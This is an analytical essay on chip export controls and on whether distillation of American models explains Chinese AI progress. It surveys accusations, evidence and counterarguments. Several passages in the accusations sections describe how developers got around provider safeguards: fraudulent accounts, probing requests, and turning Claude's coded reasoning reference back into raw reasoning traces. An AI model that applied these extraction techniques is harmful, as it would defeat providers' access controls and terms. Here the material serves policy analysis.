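# Distillation, Chinese AI progress and the case for chip export controls

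## What chip controls are meant to protect, and how distillation could get around them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time the default has been to refuse one. The aim is to limit Chinese developers' compute, the computing power used to research, train and run AI models. Chinese models have still stayed close to US frontier models (the most capable of their time), trailing them by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. US companies and agencies say that much of this progress comes from distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Others attribute it mainly to the Chinese developers' own research and engineering. If the US companies and agencies are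 right, Chinese developers are getting part of what the chip export controls protect from the text that US models produce.

### What compute is for

Developers need chips before, during and after training a model. Researchers run many small experiments to learn which designs and data work before committing to a full training run. Developers also use finished models to write, grade and filter training data for new ones. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter article by Nathan Lambert, a member of the team behind the American research model Olmo 3, reports that the team used millions of GPU-hours on such data. A GPU is the usual kind of AI chip, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Serving users also takes chips, because the model has to run for every request.

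The final training run attracts the most attention but can be a small part of what an AI developer spends. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2,788,000 GPU-hours for its V3 model of December 2024, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Both figures appear in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The first is the rental price of one run and the second is the purchase price of a whole fleet of servers, but a developer needs something like that fleet to work out what the final run should be.

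The controls rest on the premise that a developer with fewer chips tries fewer ideas, trains smaller models or trains them for less time, and serves fewer customers. Its models end up weaker, and fewer people, companies and armed forces use them. Better algorithms and better data also improve models, according to CSIS, which cites estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. A developer can therefore make up for missing chips, at least for a while, but a rival with more chips can use the same methods. In a passage that CSIS quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that companies use efficiency gains to build smarter models, not to save money.

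The official purpose of the chip controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces them, describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The rules also cover civilian companies. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains that China makes its best commercial AI available to the armed forces under its policy of "military-civil fusion", so controls on military buyers alone would achieve little.

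### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The first rules, of October 7, 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. (Large models are trained on many chips at once, and slow links leave the chips idle.) According to CSIS, US officials expected the rules to keep the A100 and the coming H100, the best chips from the American designer Nvidia, out of China and to leave Chinese buyers with the V100 of 2017. They assumed that designing a new chip to stay below one of the limits would take years. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. By blowing some of these fuses, it slowed the A100's links without reducing its processing power, and it could legally sell the result as the A800. A lightly re-engineered H100 followed as the H800. Former officials told CSIS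 that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not act until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China passed $9 billion, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on H800s. CSIS finds good evidence for this in the model's design, much of which makes sense only as a way to work around slow connections between chips. The best-known Chinese success under the controls therefore owes a good deal to hardware that Nvidia sold legally.

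The October 2023 rules replaced the test for interconnect speed with one for performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. They also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through middlemen (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*), and covered more chipmaking tools. By then, China's own production had become a worry. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the controls' 14/16-nanometre threshold (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*). A further package in December 2024 added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also put 140 more entities on the US government's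 trade blacklist.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 friendly countries would have had free access to chips, most other countries would have had conditional access, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it kept the older controls on China.

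Then came the main relaxation. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, two generations behind Nvidia's present best. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, among them:

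- shipments to China and Macau of no more than half the quantity that went to US customers
- independent testing of the chips in the United States
- a 25% tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China

After that, the Chinese government limited imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The first H200s reached ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent only in August 2026, under import licences that the government grants case by case. Each company's allowance is reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received around 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed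 Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason.

US policy still allows licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia is making none. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the US government has never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips. Trump suggested in November that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced.

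### The rule on overseas data centres

Companies can use chips they don't own by renting time on them. According to a panellist on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, by early 2025 ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services, and Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, a good part of it for Chinese companies. It was unclear whether this was legal. The 2023 rules barred exports to third countries of chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that rents chip time to a Chinese customer.

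Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know provides, or will provide, large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak rate of operations by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, at 15,832 units each, or 223 of the newer B300s would cross it. Digitally linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer across them.

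A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. Running day and night, it would need about five months to supply the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model.

Operators already selling more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts. Chip sellers must collect evidence of who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre will not provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The Business Times' *US chip curbs,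 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that people close to Chinese developers already speak of delays.

The rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, so a Chinese company might be able to rent chips in Virginia that it may not rent in Johor. BIS also now maintains that its 2023 rules already forbade supplying chips to foreign data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions "significant but contestable".

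### How developers train a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a small unit of text, often part of a word. During training, chips do the calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve those probabilities.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from very large datasets and picks up most of its general knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then imitates chosen example answers. People used to write these answers, but model-written ones have "largely won" at this stage, says Lambert in *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods. Next, the developer usually collects comparisons between pairs of answers, made by people or other models, and trains the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the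 model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers repeat the later stages many times.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and many US companies hide it from users.

### Two meanings of distillation

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015, and in their sense the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6%, "Melbourne" 2%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Write $q(k)$ for the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p(k)$ for the student's. Training then reduces

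$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{k} q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. At every position the student thus learns the right answer and also which wrong answers are nearly right, and by how much.

In today's looser sense, distillation means training on the text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the loss is just

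$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p(\text{Canberra})$$

This version loses the 6% for "Sydney". Lambert shows that it approximates the fuller version, using a single output in place of everything the teacher might have written. It is also the same as SFT, with the teacher replacing the human writer.

Outsiders can use only the second kind on a closed model. They reach the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send it requests and receive responses, and Interconnects explains that an API does not expose the probabilities the first kind needs. Anyone can get those probabilities from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, by running it themselves. Matching token by token also normally requires both models to cut text into the same tokens, which is one reason the first kind works well within a single company's family of models. American developers routinely distil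 their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The reasoning trace a model produces may be more useful for training a student model than its final answer, but closed APIs no longer return the trace. Lambert says developers have responded by trying to trick models into revealing their traces and by using open-weight models as teachers more often.

### How outputs could replace chips

Extraction is collecting a provider's outputs at scale, against its terms or access limits, to train a competing model. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse several Chinese developers of it. It appeals to a developer without enough chips because the provider's chips generate the data, and the answers reflect years of experiments and training that the developer did not have to pay for. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and says that getting into a "banned" API is far easier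 than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs and setting them up. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan likewise presents distillation as one way Chinese developers cope with scarce compute, alongside their work on efficiency.

Distillation is only a partial substitute for a developer's own compute. The student's developer still has to pre-train a model and fine-tune it on the outputs collected from the teacher. Interconnects notes that in reinforcement learning (RL) the model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, and that generating them takes most of the compute. A teacher can still help by writing the tasks or grading the results. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says distillation partly gets around chip controls and predicts that the controls will limit how much distillation a developer can do.

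### What follows from the catch-up

Chinese developers came close to the frontier during four years of chip controls, and people have drawn opposite lessons from this. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed because Chinese engineers had learned to do without the restricted chips. CSIS sees some merit in the claim that the controls failed to hold China back, but rejects the idea that strong AI no longer needs many advanced chips.

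Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that because outsiders cannot see the distillation, they mistake the resulting progress for proof that chip controls do not work. A third explanation is that the chips arrived by other routes. Some came legally, as the A800 and H800 did. Others were smuggled in, or stayed abroad and were rented out. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also describes these last two routes. SemiAnalysis has claimed that DeepSeek's fleet includes at least 10,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia could never legally sell in China.

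These explanations can all be true at once. In a later essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic itself attributes how close Chinese developers are to their American rivals to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation.

Knowing how much of their progress Chinese developers borrowed would not settle whether chip controls still work. If they borrowed most of it, their results are weak evidence of what they can do alone with the chips they have, and the shortage may be hurting them badly. Yet a critic could reply that a lead is hardly worth protecting with chip controls if rivals can copy it through an API within months. If they borrowed very little, that looks bad for the controls, but the same engineers with twice the chips might have drawn level with the United States or gone ahead, in which case the controls gave the United States some time. And if the developers relied mostly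 on H800s and rented chips, the controls were barely in force against them, and their progress is better evidence about the loopholes than about the policy.

The two questions also require different evidence. Researchers could find out how much a model learned from its teacher by comparing students trained with and without the teacher's outputs, or by looking for traces of the teacher in the finished model. Judging whether chip controls work requires estimating how good Chinese models would be, and how widely people would use them, if Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted. Extraction affects only part of that, because serving a copied model to users takes as many chips as serving an original of the same design.

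## The view that extraction explains the catch-up

The strongest official statement of this view is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In this advisory of September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI name six Chinese developers and call distillation the "critical core" of how those companies build AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, the White House science office and CNAS hold broadly the same view, though each argues only some of its steps. Put together, the argument runs:

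1. Chinese developers extract outputs from American models on a very large scale.
2. Much of the strength of Chinese models comes from those outputs.
3. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore no evidence that chip export controls have failed.
4. Extraction does not free a developer from needing advanced chips.
5. The United States should therefore keep the controls and also block extraction.

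Strong public evidence shows that extraction happens, but the evidence that Chinese models depend on it is mostly indirect. The conclusion about chip controls relies heavily on that dependence.

### The accusations so far

Just Security dates the first signs of extraction to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

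In February 2026, OpenAI gave more details in a letter to the House select committee on China, and Google's Threat Intelligence Group did so in a published report. Both are dated February 12 in Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. According to CNAS, Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in a single campaign to extract reasoning traces, but did not name who was responsible. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" of Chinese extraction, in which operators changed their methods as OpenAI added protections.

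On February 23, Anthropic accused three developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, aimed at programming and using software tools. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, accounted for over 3.4 million, aimed at those skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, under 1% of the total. It asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning, grades on answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the last of these to teach its own models to avoid censored topics.

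In an April 23 White House memorandum known as NSTM-4, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

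In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges, more than the three February campaigns combined. In July, the Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its new Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026).

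The largest figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers seven Chinese developers. The table shows them beside the February counts, and every number is a minimum.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
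| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | none | no count | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek averaged roughly 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks. Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million a day and averaged about 1.6 million if its campaign ran for the whole three months.

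The companies also used their exchanges for different purposes. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then turned the results into examples for supervised fine-tuning. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations and programming sessions through Claude to produce training data.

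Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way around one of Anthropic's main protections. Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of the raw reasoning, so that a later request can pick up where the last one stopped. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the raw reasoning. They also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot handled almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, using an American company's chips to serve its own users, and saved at least some of the answers for training.

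The joint advisory followed on September 8. It adds StepFun to the accused developers and extends the accusation beyond Claude to OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies list 18 American models for Moonshot alone. They say Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen at programming and customer service, and that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models for its Step 4. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

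### How the accusers identified the developers

A provider can see the text of each request, the account and payment method behind it, the network address it came from, and the account's behavior over time. Anthropic used all of these. In February it said it had matched network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their platforms. It used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so when Anthropic released a new Claude model, it could watch MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

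Volume and repetition help to distinguish extraction from ordinary heavy use. A request for a careful data analysis looks innocent on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Help Net Security lists other warning signs from the advisory, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately.

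Such methods are good at showing that someone is collecting outputs. It is harder to tell which company is behind each account, because most of the traffic passes through resellers known as transfer stations, which mix many customers' requests. Some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Employees of these companies also use Claude for ordinary programming, as the agencies say MiniMax employees did. How much of the traffic came from each company, and how much of it was extraction, is therefore less certain than the fact that extraction took place.

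Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic has not published the request logs, account records or matching metadata. Publishing them would expose customers' data and show extractors what to avoid. In September Anthropic again claimed "high confidence" and described in detail what the operators did, but it said much less about how it had linked them to each company.

The NSA, CISA and FBI explain even less. The part of their advisory that names the companies lists models, dates and skills, but doesn't explain how the agencies established each case. Some of its details, such as MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours, also appear in Anthropic's February disclosure, so the agencies' account is probably not fully independent of Anthropic's. The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale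 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they infer this and present no direct evidence of state direction.

The dates in the entry on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the 12 models came out later. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may be including later updates released under the same names, in which case most of the list doesn't apply to the original V3 and R1.

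Moonshot's entry raises smaller doubts. The agencies say the company used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When Anthropic described Moonshot's requests in September, it said they went mostly to Opus models and did not mention Fable 5. The 18 models also include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so Moonshot needed no fraudulent account to obtain its outputs.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kimi is cheaper than American models and that US companies are increasingly choosing such alternatives. Anthropic has long lobbied for chip controls, and it can point to extraction when people argue that the controls have failed. US officials reopened sales of the H200 in January, which gives them some reason to prefer an explanation for Chinese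 progress other than chips. American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over their own training data, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The accusers' interests are a better reason to be cautious about what they infer from the logs than to doubt the logs themselves. Three American developers have separately reported extraction, and Anthropic's disclosures are embarrassing for Anthropic too, because they show how often its protections failed.

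### What Chinese researchers have written about it

The best evidence from outside the dispute comes from Chinese institutions' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). It found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies selling software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

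Extraction can take only a few thousand answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and translating them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model Alibaba had already released. They could reuse the examples without going back to OpenAI. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

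Alibaba researchers published similar work in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents linked to China's military and security services. In one of them, a unit of the People's Liberation Army described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code. The unit then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that the model could run inside military networks, Military Times reports.

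These documents are independent of Anthropic's and the government's claims, and they leave little doubt that the practice is common. But most of them describe small or specialised models fine-tuned for a particular task. They contain little information about how the leading developers trained their best models, which is the point in dispute. Much of the work also used far less data than the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's disclosures.

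### From extraction to dependence

Extraction explains the catch-up only if developers collected the outputs, trained on them, and ended up with much better models than they would otherwise have had. The disclosures establish that developers collected the outputs, and there is decent evidence that they trained on them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the extracted reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs, so Anthropic could presumably see fairly directly what went into them. Zhipu had Claude write training tasks, filter data and judge its models' answers.

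Evidence that extraction greatly improved the models is much weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer it from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale measures how hard the developers tried. The agencies also say that extraction makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but give no figures for either. They call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* notes, but the technical report did not mention distilled data. The agencies do not estimate what that data was worth.

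CNAS argues that the companies' use of extraction is evidence that it works. They are capable, well-funded businesses in a highly competitive market, and extraction would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not helping them. Their behaviour since then supports this argument. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the customers' exchanges. Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, but switched to models with weaker safeguards when Fable 5's spoiled the results.

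This is a good reason to think that extraction is worth its cost to these companies, but it is weak evidence of how much they gain, because the cost is low enough that a modest improvement would justify it. The companies share premium subscriptions among many users and buy access from resellers at a fraction of the official price, and some of those resellers pay with stolen cards. A company may also extract data that it could have produced itself, more slowly or at greater expense. In that case, losing access would delay its next model but not prevent it.

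CNAS offers three further pieces of evidence:

- Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer, Zhang Chi, appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread.
- Epoch AI measured improvements on particular tests in some publicly available distilled models.
- China has few companies that supply expert-written data and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so its developers may be getting such material from American models.

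The remarks by Wang and Zhang are some evidence, since neither has an obvious reason to flatter American companies, but they are two people's impressions. Epoch AI's results show what distillation done openly can do for smaller models, but they don't measure its effect on the leading Chinese ones. The shortage of data suppliers fits CNAS's explanation, but large developers could also be making the data in-house.

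A US official told Reuters anonymously that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations, also speaking anonymously, disagreed, saying it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic has the most relevant evidence, but has not published it. It says its research found "significant uplift" from distillation in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It says it also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges barely touch on those subjects. If that is right, a developer gets more from extraction than the skills it targets. But Anthropic gives no numbers and does not describe the models it tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether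 the uplift amounts to a few weeks of progress or a year.

CNAS acknowledges that the effect of extraction is hard to measure. A proper test would train the same Chinese model with and without the extracted data, but nobody outside the companies has the model or the data. CNAS still argues that policymakers should act on what they know. That is reasonable for a measure such as blocking fraudulent accounts, which is worth doing even if extraction adds little, but it is a weaker argument for the claim that extraction explains most of China's progress.

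Extraction could also matter more than the counts suggest because, once one Chinese developer has trained on American outputs and published its model, others can distil from that model freely. A developer that has never used Claude may still benefit from exchanges that Moonshot or Alibaba collected. This supports the case for a large effect but makes the effect harder to detect, because there may be no unaffected Chinese developer to compare against.

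### Whether the catch-up still counts against the controls

If Chinese models owe much of their strength to the outputs of American models, Anthropic is right that their progress is poor evidence against the export controls. That would weaken an objection to the controls, but it would not be evidence for them.

The argument is also much stronger for recent models than for earlier ones. V3 and R1 did more than any other models to convince people that the controls had failed. The public evidence of extraction for that period consists of Microsoft's observations in 2024, Sacks's statement and an advisory that mostly lists later models. DeepSeek may well have used OpenAI's outputs, but no one has published how many. The campaigns for which Anthropic has published large counts of exchanges began later, and most of those exchanges date from 2026. Extraction may therefore explain a good part of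 how Chinese developers are keeping up now, but much less of how they first got close.

### Can extraction both undermine and reinforce the controls?

Anthropic claims that extraction undermines chip controls because it gives Chinese developers another way to close the gap. Yet the company also claims that extraction reinforces the case for the controls, because doing it at scale "requires access to advanced chips".

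Both claims can be true, but only under a condition that Anthropic does not state. The invented scores below compare one developer's model with and without chip controls, and with and without extraction.

| | Score with few chips | Score with many chips | What the controls cost the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extraction | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Extraction, where outputs mostly replace chips | 75 | 85 | 10 |
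| Extraction, where outputs are most useful with many chips | 65 | 95 | 30 |

In both rows with extraction, the developer with few chips does better than 60, so extraction undermines the controls. The developer also does better with more chips in both rows, so chips still matter. But in the middle row the controls hold the developer back by only half as much as they do without extraction, which weakens the case for them. The case is stronger only in the last row. To show that extraction reinforces the controls, Anthropic would need evidence that outputs are worth more to a developer with many chips than to one with few, not just evidence that using the outputs takes some chips.

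The accusers' own statements suggest both that extracted outputs replace chips and that developers need chips to use them. According to Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*, the agencies warn that distillation can reduce the need for compute, electricity and basic research. CNAS observes that because American infrastructure generates the data, Chinese developers' own chips are free for other work. Both describe outputs replacing chips, as in the middle row. But CNAS also makes an argument closer to the last row, that chip controls limit how much extracted data a developer can use to improve its models and how widely it can offer those models to users.

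Anthropic claims that restricted access to chips limits the *scale* of extraction. This is doubtful if "extraction" means collecting outputs, which takes almost no advanced chips of the developer's own, unlike training on the outputs or serving the finished model. Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek in its February disclosure and 12.1 million in two weeks of July, while the controls on the best chips stayed in place. Better detection may account for some of that rise, but it is hard to see any sign that a shortage of chips held it back. The claim is more plausible if it means that the controls limit what developers can do with the outputs, in which case it depends on how much compute training on them needs.

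The two policies that the accusers recommend, chip controls and blocking extraction, are also separable. If outputs mostly replace chips, blocking extraction becomes more urgent, because the controls achieve less while extraction continues. If outputs are most useful to developers with plenty of chips, the controls already limit some of the damage. Someone who thinks chip controls are a mistake could still want American companies to stop the fraudulent accounts. When Axios asked OpenAI's Greg Brockman whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue".

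## The view that Chinese developers advance mainly by their own work

Chinese ministries, Chinese companies and several independent researchers reject the claim that extraction explains why Chinese developers are catching up. The Chinese government calls the American accusations baseless. Moonshot denies the accusation against Kimi K3 and credits the model to its own engineering. Nathan Lambert accepts that extraction happens and wants American companies to stop it, but thinks it adds fairly little to the finished models. Beren Millidge, of the AI developer Zyphra, thinks Chinese developers could manage without it. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that some Chinese developers rely on it and others hardly need it.

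The government and Moonshot are right only if the accusations they deny are false, but the researchers' arguments would hold even if every count Anthropic has published were correct. An input can be useful and widely used but still replaceable.

### Denials from China

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) first responded on July 27, after the Trump administration accused Moonshot. It said that Chinese companies had long done basic research and relied on themselves. It pointed out that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, and that some already lead in certain skills, such as front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies distil American models while also arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

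Release dates give some reason to doubt that Chinese developers distilled the very newest models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, judges that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But release dates don't rule out distillation from older models.

After the joint advisory of September 8, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The companies have said little about the accusations, but they have published a lot about how they build their models. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) bases its case on those publications. It argues that distillation can bring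 a student model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot transfer the design of the teacher's network or the methods for running it cheaply. That is largely right, since neither is visible in the text a model writes.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a model writes a reply, each new token depends on the tokens before it. For every earlier token, the model holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter for the next one, and the values to draw information from those tokens. Recomputing these lists for each new token would be wasteful, so the chips keep them in memory, in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text.

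Models do this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), earlier methods shrank the cache by using fewer heads for keys and values, but they performed less well. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced in its V2 model, compresses the keys and values of all the heads together. Write $h_t$ for the numbers that represent token $t$ at one layer of the model. In slightly simplified form, the method in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is

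$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{UK} c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{UV} c_t$$

The matrix $W^{D}$ turns $h_t$ into a much shorter list, $c_t$. The other two matrices rebuild the keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$ from it. The chips store only $c_t$ and a small extra key that records the token's position. Training sets all three matrices, so the model learns which information to keep in $c_t$. DeepSeek reports performance comparable to that of standard attention.

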